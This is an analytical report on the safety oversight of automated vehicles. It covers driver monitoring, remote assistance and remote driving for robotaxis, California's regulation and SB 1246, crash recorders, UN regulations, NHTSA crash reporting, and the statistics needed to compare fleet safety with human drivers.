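Supporters of better monitoring can point to the Tesla study, in which warnings made drivers respond within seconds and escalations fell by almost two-thirds. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, told IIHS that escalating reminders are "very effective" at changing behaviour, but that better safeguards must ensure that drivers actually pay more attention. Carmakers can improve many existing cars by changing the software. People already own millions of these cars, so monitoring would be worthwhile even if no more were sold.

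Critics reply that the problem is the task of supervising itself. Attention declines even among people who are trying to stay alert, drivers learn to do whatever satisfies the monitoring sensor, and more than a quarter of Victor and colleagues' participants hit an object they were looking at. These critics think stricter monitoring mostly makes a bad job more unpleasant, and that a system should either leave the driver enough to do or need no supervision at all.

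The best evidence for removing the supervisor comes from driverless taxis. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) estimated that Waymo's driverless vehicles had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, per mile, than human drivers in the same areas and years. They ran into the back of another vehicle, a typical crash for someone who isn't looking, at a 91% lower rate. These results show that a vehicle can do well without a person inside watching the road, but not that a private car with partial automation would be safer if its owner stopped watching. A system that drives over pieces of wood will do so more often if the driver isn't paying attention. Waymo also uses more sensors, limits where its vehicles drive and has staff to help them.

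Conditional automation lets the person look away until the system asks them to take over, which removes only part of their job. It no longer requires constant attention, which people cannot sustain, but the system must handle every emergency in the seconds before the person is ready. At 130 km/h, it must drive at least 361 metres competently by itself, including through any hazard on the way. A company that cannot demonstrate this should not tell customers that they may look away.

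Another, cheaper option is for carmakers to keep emergency braking and blind-spot warnings but stop cars from steering for long periods, or have the steering help only while the driver steers too. This would reduce safety very little if partial automation has no measurable benefit, but drivers would lose help they value. One of the Delft interviewees, who could not see to the right, relied on Autopilot to get through Atlanta's highways. The blind-spot display, which this driver also praised, could remain, but drivers would lose the relief from fatigue on long journeys.

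Whether to approve a system that relies on driver supervision should depend on how ordinary drivers behave once they are used to it. Before approval, a company could lend the system to a few hundred people for at least two months, record where they look, and then test them in a simulator with a failure that triggers no warning. The regulator would set in advance how many must avoid the crash, perhaps by comparing them with people driving an ordinary car. If too many fail, the company could restrict the system to lower speeds, give the driver more of the steering, or build a system that doesn't need supervision. After approval, checks should measure how long drivers look away from the road, because the number of escalated warnings can fall even as attention gets worse.

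## What records of driverless services show about remote supervision

Remote staff supervise driverless taxis, even though these have no driver whose attention can drift. Most of the staff don't watch the road, and can help only if the vehicle sends a request and somebody is free to answer.

### One request about a school bus

Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended, signals that Texas law requires drivers to stop for. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is still investigating what followed, but its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

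The driverless taxi correctly stopped for a school bus before any other vehicle did. Its software then sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the taxi passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. There was no crash.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) presents remote assistance as advice that the driving software can use or reject. The ability to reject advice is good protection when an agent suggests a path and the sensors detect a cyclist in it. It is much weaker protection against a wrong answer to a question of fact, because the software sends such questions when it is unsure. To reject the agent's "No", the software would have needed more confidence in its own view of the bus than it had when it sent the question.

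A stricter rule could let a vehicle accept "yes, stay stopped" from one agent but require a second agent to confirm "no, go ahead" near a school bus or an emergency. The second check would add a few seconds. It would not catch every error, since both agents might be looking at the same poor image.

The agent may have made a mistake or had a bad camera view. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report critical of the industry from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, raises the possibility that the agent had no US driving licence or saw an outdated picture, but neither explanation fits well. Waymo's overseas staff need only a local licence, but this agent worked in Michigan. A typical delay of 0.15 seconds matters little when a bus has been stopped long enough for several cars to pass it.

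Waymo had told NHTSA a month earlier that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software, after the regulator began looking into taxis that passed school buses. Updating the driving software does not correct mistakes by the remote agents who assist the vehicles. Investigators therefore need to examine the wording of the question the agent received, the image on the agent's screen and the agent's training, as well as the software.

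Remote staff also deal with the aftermath of collisions. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo taxi travelling at 17 miles an hour braked but still hit a student on foot, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent in Novi called emergency services and later directed the taxi to the kerb, where it waited for police.

### What Waymo and Tesla told a senator

In February 2026, Senator Markey sent seven companies 14 questions about their remote staff. Their replies varied greatly in detail, and Waymo's was the fullest. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that staff can only advise the company's driverless lorries, and that a lorry would pull off the road safely if nobody answered. Only Tesla described a service in which staff may drive the vehicle remotely, but it skipped several questions.

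| | Waymo, 17 February 2026 | Tesla, 26 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 70 on duty at any time | Not given |
| Location | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto |
| Driving licence | Required, but a Philippine one is enough for staff there | US licence held for at least three years |
| Training | Separate certification for each type of request; retraining every six months | Classroom and behind-the-wheel training, simulated cases, approval by a team lead |
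| Typical one-way delay | 0.15 seconds from US centres, 0.25 seconds from abroad | Not given |
| Powers | Advice, plus a tool to prompt a stopped vehicle forward at 2 mph, never used outside training | Advice, short nudges, and direct driving at up to 10 mph |
| How often staff help | Withheld | Not given |

Waymo's 70 agents supported a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles. About half of the agents work in the Philippines. A team in the United States handles harder cases, such as collisions and conversations with the police. Waymo told the senator that agents answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies. If so, a count of all requests would overstate how much the vehicles depend on people. Waymo also withheld the number of requests that agents resolved.

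The longer signal delay from the Philippines, which Senator Markey's office emphasizes, seems to be a minor problem for remote assistance. The signal takes an extra tenth of a second each way, while the agent needs several seconds to look at the scene and respond. Language, knowledge of American road signs and the quality of supervision probably matter more, and Waymo says it tests overseas staff on English and trains them on local road rules. Markey's stronger objection is that no federal standard covers any of this.

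The companies also disagree widely about how long a person can do the job well. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, has shifts of less than eight hours and requires a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Both companies say their policies manage fatigue. They could check whether the longer shifts are a problem by comparing the rate of wrong answers in the first and last hours of a shift, using sessions they already log and review.

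### Remote driving and the Austin crashes

A remote driver's mistake affects the vehicle directly, while a remote assistant's mistake has to pass through the driving software first. A remote driver also needs a continuous picture, and a delay that hardly matters to an assistant can be dangerous when driving remotely. If video and commands together take 0.3 seconds, a car travels about 1.3 metres in that time at 10 miles an hour and almost nine metres at 65.

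Tesla told Markey in a letter that its staff take direct control only as a last resort. The car must be moving at no more than 2 miles an hour when they take over, though elsewhere in the letter Tesla says it must be stationary. They cannot drive it faster than 10 miles an hour. The purpose is to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to collect it, which helps anyone stuck behind it.

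Two crashes in Austin show the risk. Tesla described both in crash reports that it filed with NHTSA and at first redacted. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) summarises all 17 reports from those months.

In July 2025, a Tesla stopped on the right side of a street and did not move forward. The safety monitor, an employee riding in the car, asked for help. A remote driver took control, accelerated, turned left across the street, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. Electrek reports that the crash caused an injury that did not require a hospital stay, though Alvarez's summary mentions no injury.

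In January 2026, a safety monitor asked for help with navigation. The remote driver took over while the car was stationary, drove straight ahead and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 miles an hour, scraping the front wing and a tyre. In both cases the car carried a safety monitor and no passengers.

The published narratives don't describe the remote driver's view, the delay on the link or what the driver had tried before taking control. They also don't explain why the safety monitor in the car didn't stop it, though stopping it in the second or two before the impact might have been difficult. The speed limit probably kept the damage small, but a car at 9 miles an hour can still seriously injure a pedestrian.

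Tesla reported a third crash during remote driving in May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) says the car hit a hidden tree stump at 2 miles an hour while a remote worker was helping it out of a dead-end street. Electrek adds that every remote intervention mentioned in a crash report ended in a collision, but crash reports don't include successful interventions, and Tesla doesn't disclose how many there were.

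The Austin reports give some reason for concern. In eight of the 17, Alvarez lists another road user as the cause. Of the remaining nine crashes, two happened during remote driving, which is a large share for something Tesla calls a rare last resort. However, remote drivers take over in awkward places where the software has already got stuck, so they would probably crash more often per mile even if they drove well. A fair test would compare them with employees who go to the car and drive it out of similar places.

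These crashes are also hard to find in the records. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces the report on the construction barricade crash, which lists the automated system as engaged and the type of driver or operator as "None". Only the written narrative shows that a person was driving. Tesla first used the code for a remote operator in the Houston report. Regulators should require this code whenever a person has driven the vehicle remotely in the minute before a crash, and a separate code for remote assistance.

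### When many vehicles need help at once

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and stranded Waymo taxis. Waymo said afterwards that its vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. The power cut caused a surge in these requests, and slow replies added to the congestion.

The second stoppage happened on the evening of 4 July 2026, when fireworks drew more than 100,000 people to the San Francisco waterfront. The website News Anyway, drawing on other outlets, reports that Waymo vehicles got stuck in the gridlock, blocked traffic lanes and trapped public shuttle buses carrying thousands of people trying to leave. Some of the taxis were already struggling with the traffic before the fireworks began. Waymo temporarily withdrew its cars from the city's freeways afterwards.

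More staff might have helped during the power cut, because an agent could tell a vehicle that it was safe to cross. More staff would have helped less on 4 July, since an agent cannot suggest a path through a solid crowd. The remedy there was to keep the taxis away from the waterfront before the roads filled up. No public count of the stranded vehicles or their requests shows how much of the delay on either night came from a lack of staff.

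A company can have plenty of remote staff on most days and far too few on a bad one. Suppose, for example, that each of 3,000 vehicles needs one minute of help every two hours. Together they send 1,500 requests an hour, which keep 25 workers busy on average. If the requests are unrelated, the number of busy workers will usually be between 15 and 35, so with 70 on duty, hardly any vehicle would have to wait.

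Suppose a power cut makes 1,000 vehicles send a request at the same moment. If each request takes one minute, the workers help 70 vehicles a minute, and the last vehicles wait about 14 minutes. If each request takes three minutes, the last vehicles wait about 42 minutes. The other 2,000 vehicles also keep sending about 17 requests a minute, so even with one-minute requests, the queue takes about 19 minutes to clear.

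The 3,000 vehicles and 70 workers match Waymo's figures, but the other numbers are invented because Waymo does not publish how often its vehicles need help or for how long. The real wait could be shorter, since some of the fleet is always parked or charging, or longer, since not every agent is certified for every type of request.

To keep the longest wait in the example to two minutes, the company would need 334 workers, and on an average day 309 would have nothing to do. Reducing the number of requests would be cheaper. If one person could confirm the power cut for the whole fleet, and 90% of the affected vehicles could then cross junctions without help, only 100 would send a request and the last vehicle would wait one minute. Because a wrong message to the whole fleet would be dangerous, any fleet-wide message should need approval from two people and expire automatically.

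Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it makes fewer vehicles available to passengers when its remote staff are too busy. This is sensible when demand builds slowly, as before a fireworks display, but it does little for vehicles already on the road when the power fails.

When a vehicle loses contact with remote staff, it stops. The companies present this as proof that the vehicle is safe without them, while Senator Markey's report treats it as evidence that the vehicle depends on them. Both have a point, because a vehicle that can stop by itself may not need remote staff to avoid a collision, but it may need them to get moving again, and until then it can block an ambulance.

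### A federal warning about emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles that the agency had identified "a clear pattern" of vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers (NHTSA, 2026). Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

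Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system's inadequacy even when nothing in it has broken. He rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". His view puts the main responsibility on the driving software, which makes sense because a vehicle that doesn't recognise an emergency scene won't send a request for help with it.

The letter names no company and gives no number of incidents. Axios interpreted it as aimed at Waymo, which then operated driverless vehicles in 11 American cities (*Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses*, 2026). Waymo may have had the most incidents simply because it had the most vehicles on the road. An incident rate per million miles would help settle this if it included blocked streets as well as crashes.

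Morrison asked the companies to present their solutions in meetings by the end of July and threatened enforcement against those that did not address serious safety concerns. No company appears to have published a reply. Waymo responded to a separate letter in which San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked California to make companies prove that their vehicles can cope with major disruptions. According to News Anyway, Waymo said that it appreciated his input, that its taxis had successfully served events such as the World Cup, and that it would keep working with the city, but the reported response included no explanation of what it would do differently at the next fireworks display.

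### California's rules of April 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already tightened its rules. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out three measures directly relevant to these problems.

Companies must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds, and each vehicle must have a two-way voice link. Firefighters therefore no longer depend on the vehicle to alert remote staff, but the person who answers still has to find the right vehicle, understand the scene and get the vehicle to move.

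Local emergency officials can also send an electronic message that closes an area to driverless vehicles, a practice known as geofencing. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, though a taxi stuck in gridlock cannot leave. The two-minute limit seems to apply to the instruction rather than the vehicles' departure, because the California DMV's explanation of the rules refers to issuing that direction.

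These duties took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). The San Francisco fireworks were three days later. Closing the waterfront that afternoon might have prevented much of the trouble. Once the shuttles were stuck, a closure could have done little except stop more taxis from arriving. Cities should therefore plan these closures before large events, as they already do for ordinary traffic.

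The third measure lets police send the company a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" when its vehicle commits a moving violation. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, told ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company". He thought a tally of violations might be enough to motivate a company, but that what happens next is what matters. The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which it operates, so repeated notices could lead to expensive restrictions.

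The same rules, adopted by the California DMV, set qualifications and training for remote drivers and remote assistants in both commercial services and tests. Companies must also report system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. These reports should eventually provide some of the figures missing from accounts of the San Francisco stoppages.

### Senate Bill 1246

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a more demanding law, Senate Bill 1246, on 30 September 2026. It becomes operative on 1 July 2028. The official summary in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) includes these duties:

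- Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. The summary does not extend this rule to remote assistants.
- Companies must have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of remote sessions at one time.
- When a vehicle crashes or an emergency official asks for help, the company must immediately send a local incident technician. Legal 500 explains that this person must be able to tow the vehicle or move it by hand.
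- If the whole fleet fails in a way that could create a hazard, the company must tell local authorities where its vehicles are and what state they are in.
- Companies must send the DMV data on response times and obstructions every quarter, and the DMV must publish summary statistics.

For commercial vehicles without manual controls, remote staff must be able to put the vehicle in neutral, move it as an emergency official directs, or turn it off. This lets firefighters have the vehicle moved even though it has no steering wheel.

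The rule on capacity is the most relevant to a surge, but its effect depends heavily on how the DMV interprets it. A network that can carry 1,000 video links at once is of little use if only 70 people are there to answer them. The "maximum number" could also mean the number at the busiest moment so far or at the busiest moment a company should expect, which might be very different for a new service.

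Cities and counties will be able to sue a company whose vehicle blocks emergency workers for more than 30 minutes, with penalties of up to $10,000 per vehicle. That is a long time for someone waiting for an ambulance. In the example with one-minute requests, every vehicle would get help well before 30 minutes had passed, so the penalty would give the company no reason to hire more staff. The technicians could make a bigger difference, but the law gives the DMV until July 2028 to set guidelines on how quickly they should arrive.

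### The industry's case and the cities' case

An earlier version of the bill was much stricter. According to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *No Driver, No Oversight?*, it would have guaranteed emergency workers a contact at the scene within 10 minutes and stopped companies from having one person monitor dozens of vehicles. *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, from the Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours free markets, objected to these requirements. It pointed out that the bill imposed the same conditions on remote drivers and remote assistants, although their jobs are very different. It also criticised the minimum of one remote worker for every three vehicles, arguing that the ratio had no connection to how often vehicles need help.

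With the illustrative fleet of 3,000, the ratio would require 1,000 workers, although only 25 are busy on average. That number is hard to justify on an ordinary day, but it would have been exactly enough for the imagined power cut. Improving the software would not reduce the number required, since a vehicle that needed help once a year would require as many workers as one that needed it every hour. A limit on waiting times would be better, because a company could meet it by hiring people, improving the software or running fewer vehicles.

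The companies also argue that their vehicles prevent injuries. Waymo told Markey that its vehicles, over 127 million miles, had been in 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. If that is right, rules that keep the vehicles off the road could lead to more deaths. But a taxi that stops in front of a fire engine may never appear in a crash record, so a service with a low crash rate could still obstruct emergency workers.

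The cities' case is mainly about who pays when a driverless vehicle stalls. Writing for the League of California Cities, Conklin (2026) argues in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that existing law did not require companies to help at the scene, so local emergency workers could end up dealing with the stalled vehicles. A company that employs too few people saves on wages, while the city pays for the police officer who redirects traffic. Senator Dave Cortese, the bill's author, likewise objects to emergency workers being "left waiting on hold" (Office of Senator Dave Cortese, *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Advances*).

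Lurie wants companies to show, before they expand, that they can clear disabled vehicles quickly, reroute in emergencies, share live data and withstand surges in traffic. But some failures appear only in a large fleet, since 20 taxis can't produce 1,000 requests. A regulator could let a fleet grow in steps, basing each step on how the service handled the last busy holiday or power cut.

The final law leaves out the fixed ratio and the 10-minute deadline. Legal 500 reports that developers did not actively support it, though the amendments appear to have met some of their concerns. Most of what the cities gained will not take effect for almost two years. A federal bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would require an emergency hotline and national performance standards, but according to Legal 500, Congress is unlikely to act on it this session.

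### What company disclosures leave unverified

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often remote staff help their vehicles, but Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The drop may reflect rapid progress, but these figures are shares, not totals, and Motional could need as much remote help as before if other kinds of request had grown enough.

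The companies argue that these figures are trade secrets and that the public could misunderstand them. The second argument has some merit. A cautious company might program its vehicles to request help whenever there is any doubt. It would then report more requests and look worse than a company whose vehicles proceed when uncertain. That is a reason to publish the number of requests alongside their outcomes, including how many the agents resolved and how long the vehicles waited.

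Nobody outside the companies can tell how often remote staff give a wrong answer, or how often the software then follows it. At the request rate in the illustrative example, 3,000 vehicles would send 36,000 requests in 24 hours. If agents answered all of them and got one in 1,000 wrong, they would give 36 wrong answers. Most might be harmless, such as a mistaken report of litter on a seat. The Austin case became public partly because the school bus had cameras and the school district reported the incident.

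Waymo has let outsiders check its work more than most operators have. It told Markey that TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited its remote assistance in 2025, spent several days at one of its centres and confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's best-practice guide. Such an audit can show that agents are trained and do not drive the vehicles. It is weaker evidence that they answer correctly or that enough of them will be available during another power cut.

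Worst-case delays are also unclear. Some companies gave Markey only averages, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. May Mobility's one-way delay was usually between 0.1 and 0.14 seconds, but 0.5 seconds at worst. For assistance, though, the time until a person answers matters far more than the connection delay, and the night when hundreds of vehicles waited in a queue may not show up in an average. Companies should report the longest waits and the number of vehicles affected.

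On 31 March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance. An investigator with legal powers could inspect the logs without making trade secrets public. For a sample of requests, the investigator could compare the agent's answer with the video and check whether the software followed any bad advice. To test how a company handles a surge in requests, the regulator could send 1,000 simulated requests to the company's remote centre without warning and time how long the last one waits.

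## What fleet data can and cannot show a regulator

Remote staff help one vehicle at a time, but a regulator needs to know whether the whole fleet drives safely. The data for judging this is produced in several steps. Recorders in the vehicle store part of what happened, the company uploads part of that record, an employee turns a few events into incident reports, and officials publish totals. Each step can lose information that later analysis cannot recover.

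### What a crash recorder keeps

UNECE, the United Nations commission that hosts negotiations on vehicle rules, set minimum requirements for crash recorders in cars and light vans in *UN Regulation No 160* (2021). The recorder continuously overwrites its data and saves it only if the vehicle's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, an airbag or seat-belt tensioner fires, or a device that protects pedestrians, such as a pop-up bonnet, activates.

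When triggered, the recorder keeps the previous five seconds of speed, braking, accelerator position and steering, sampled twice a second. It also records whether features such as emergency braking and adaptive cruise control were active. It must store at least three events and must be impossible to switch off. But the regulation leaves out video, sound, location, the date and time, and information about the driver.

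The recorder may save nothing when a car hits a pedestrian, because the impact may not slow the car by 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, the threshold for recording. A 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg person at 50 km/h loses only about 2.4 km/h, and would have to be travelling at about 168 km/h to reach the threshold. Deployment of a pop-up bonnet would also trigger a recording, but the regulation does not require a car to have one. Near misses are not recorded either, because reaching the threshold requires slowing at about 1.5 g, and even very hard braking on a dry road reaches only about 1 g.

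An August 2026 draft would widen the UN's rule on crash recorders, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules. Recording would also start when the car's automatic emergency braking commands a stop. That would catch some near misses, though only those in which the car detected the danger. The draft adds the status of partial automation and the estimated time to collision to the recorded data. GlobalAutoRegs reports that governments and manufacturers still disagreed in June about how often the recorder should take samples. Under the draft, authorities could require the new version only from September 2031. In the United States, NHTSA issued a rule in December 2024 that extended the recording before a crash to 20 seconds, with ten samples a second.

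### What an automation recorder adds

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, requires an automation recorder. It logs when the system is switched on or off, takeover requests, overrides, emergency manoeuvres, severe faults and detected collisions. Each entry has a date, a time and, where relevant, a reason. Investigators must also be able to tell which software version was running. The version of the regulation in force since January 2023 added lane changes to the logged events.

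Investigators can match data from the car's two recorders because the automation recorder logs when the crash recorder triggered, but it stores times only in whole seconds. If the log shows the driver overriding the system one second before the crash, the real gap could be almost two seconds or almost nothing. That difference could decide whether a court believes the driver had any chance to steer away.

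Regulation 157 does not require the automation recorder to store video or location. The recorder can show that the system was driving, but not whether it had detected a cyclist. The regulation also does not apply to partial automation or driverless taxis, so it does not cover much of the traffic that worries the public.

### From a company's log to an incident report

Driverless taxis record far more than these regulations require, because engineers use the recordings to improve the software. Cameras and laser scanners produce too much data for a company to upload it all, so software in the vehicle usually selects the events worth keeping. It can easily detect a collision or a sudden stop, but if the vehicle drives over a fire hose without recognising it, the software may not flag the recording.

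The employee who describes a crash to the regulator may leave out the most important part. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise had video of this but did not mention the dragging in its report to NHTSA. The company later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine over the false report. If Cruise had been required to send the video with its report, leaving out the dragging would not have hidden it from NHTSA.

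News coverage is a poor substitute for mandatory reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared a database built from media reports with the collision reports that companies must file in California. The media database had between zero and four incidents a month, while the official record had up to 22 collisions. The two were not significantly correlated, even allowing for a delay of up to six months. A regulator who relied on news coverage would have missed most of the collisions and misjudged when the trend changed.

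Neither kind of record includes near misses. Most rules require a report only after injury or damage, according to *SAVeD* (2025), which presents a collection of crash and near-miss videos from social media. The videos can show how a system behaves just before it fails. But people post frightening clips and delete dull ones, so the collection cannot show how often such events happen.

### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

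A new UN regulation, adopted by the UN's vehicle forum in June 2026, would make monitoring a condition of approval for automated vehicles in general. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform after deployment. They must also run an audited safety management system throughout the life of the automated driving system.

The rule, Regulation 185, was not yet in force in late 2026. The United Nations notified governments of it on 30 July and gave them six months to object (United Nations, 2026). It becomes binding unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object, and each country may also decline to apply it. The United States takes part through a separate agreement with a parallel text. Countries in that agreement start a national process to adopt all or part of the text, and a country that decides against it must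 explain why in writing (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

Monitoring matters more under this regulation than under older ones. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports a co-chair of the drafting group as saying that the rules depend more on the safety management system, in-service monitoring and the "safety case" than on pass-or-fail vehicle tests. A safety case is the manufacturer's written argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. This approach suits software that has to handle situations no test track contains, but an error in the manufacturer's argument may go unnoticed until the vehicles are on the road.

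Manufacturers will have to report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. The accompanying guidance, still in progress, provides for short-term and periodic reports. A draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* covers a system whose driving deteriorates "beyond expected variability", even if nothing has broken. Reporting such deterioration could reveal problems long before a crash, but someone has to decide how much variability to expect. If the manufacturer decides, a high estimate at approval will mean fewer reports later.

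The regulation should also come closer to the public's wishes on video. GlobalAutoRegs reports that before the June vote, the working group on recorders agreed that images from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it should be mandatory. These images might show whether the light was red and whether the pedestrian was visible, but they would not show a vehicle that blocked an ambulance for ten minutes without touching anything.

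Officials are already discussing changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in October 2026 that manufacturers should have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. Final proposals for the next round of amendments are due by January 2029. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomes the new rules but regards them as a beginning rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology.

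### The American crash-reporting order

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes under a Standing General Order. An amended version took effect in June 2025. It applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company cannot leave out a crash because its software handed over control or switched off just before impact.

| | Automated vehicles | Partial automation |
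|---|---|---|
| Report within five days of learning about the crash | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, a pedestrian or cyclist hit, or a vehicle towed away | The same, except that a tow-away alone is not enough |
| Monthly report | Other crashes with property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | None |

Until June 2025, companies had one day to report a serious crash and ten days to update the report. They also had to report automated-vehicle crashes that caused less than $1,000 in damage. The new deadline gives them time to check facts, and a regulator loses little without reports of scraped bumpers. However, the higher damage threshold makes it harder to compare counts from before and after the change.

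A company may ask NHTSA to keep three kinds of information confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was within its operating conditions, and the written narrative. Outsiders need these three fields most to work out why a vehicle crashed. Tesla requested confidentiality for them until May 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes what the narratives revealed once they were public, including the two Austin crashes that happened during remote driving. There may be a case for withholding a sentence about an unreleased sensor, but there is hardly one for withholding the fact that a person was driving.

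### Why a count is not a rate

NHTSA's records contain 537 incidents with automated vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Most involved property damage rather than injury. The count rose 90%, but the number of crashes per mile may well have fallen, because Waymo alone drove about 70 million miles without a person at the wheel between February and September 2025, more than in all previous years combined.

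The order does not require companies to report mileage, so its data can't show which company's vehicles are safer. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a company whose vehicles drive further, or in more complicated places, has more opportunities to crash. Several companies may report the same crash, and some find out more about crashes than others. A carmaker whose cars send data over the internet will learn about crashes that another carmaker hears about only if a customer complains, so the better-informed company looks more dangerous.

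Even when crashes are measured per mile, two rates are comparable only if they count the same thing. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two vehicles. If human drivers have 100 two-car crashes in 50 million miles, their rate is two crashes per million miles, but four crash-involved vehicles per million miles. A company that counts every crash involving its own vehicles should compare its rate with the human rate of four.

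### How many miles it takes

Deaths are the outcome people most want automated vehicles to prevent and the hardest to measure. In 2024, about 1.2 people died on American roads for every 100 million vehicle miles. If a fleet's true rate is *r* deaths per mile and deaths occur independently, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so statisticians take 3/*n* as the 95% upper limit on the rate for a fleet with no deaths in *n* miles. This is called the rule of three.

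To bring that limit down to 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet needs 3 ÷ 0.000000012 miles, or about 250 million. Any death raises the requirement:

| Deaths in the record | 95% upper limit on the expected number | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than 1.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 395 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 525 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 646 million |

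Even if a fleet is twice as safe as human drivers, it has only a 22% chance of completing 250 million miles without a death, so a good fleet can easily fail this test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 20% improvement, a regulator needs data from about 12 billion miles. The death-free test would take longer in Britain because its roads are safer. At roughly five deaths per billion miles, showing that a fleet matches the British rate takes about 600 million death-free miles.

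Waymo's vehicles have not yet driven enough miles for deaths to show whether they are safer than human drivers. They had covered 127 million miles by September 2025, a distance over which human drivers would be involved in about 1.5 deaths at the American average rate. Waymo's vehicles were involved in at least two fatal crashes in that time. In one, a speeding car ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and in the other, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind. Two deaths in 127 million miles are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one-sixth of the human average to nearly five times it. The descriptions of the crashes are more informative than the number of deaths, because other people seem to have been at fault in both.

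The software also changes while the miles accumulate. If 3,000 vehicles each drive 150 miles a day, they need about 18 months to cover 250 million miles, and the company will have updated the software many times by then. Miles driven before an update remain relevant if the update only alters how the vehicle parks, but they are much less relevant if it replaces the part that detects pedestrians.

Less serious crashes happen more often, so a regulator can use them to compare a fleet with human drivers sooner. If human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, a fleet needs only 750,000 miles without one to show that it is no worse. But most injuries come from ordinary collisions at moderate speed, while a death may involve a pedestrian on a dark road. A fleet that is very good at avoiding ordinary collisions could still be bad at avoiding pedestrians in the dark.

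### Warning signs before a crash

A regulator who cannot wait for hundreds of millions of miles has to look for events that happen more often and predict crashes. Four kinds are common:

| Measure | What a rise may mean | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Vehicles leave too little room or react late | A vehicle that never detects the hazard may not record one |
| Hard braking | Poor anticipation | The vehicle may have braked correctly for someone else's mistake |
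| Rule violations | The software misreads signs, signals or markings | Some breaches are sensible, and many are harmless |
| Requests for help | The software meets more situations it can't manage | A cautious system asks more often than a reckless one |

Near misses need a precise definition. A common one uses time to collision, which is the gap between two road users divided by how fast it is closing. A vehicle 20 metres behind a cyclist and closing at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of two seconds. The regulator might count every case below 1.5 seconds, but would also have to specify how to measure the gap and how to treat cases where the cyclist is about to turn off.

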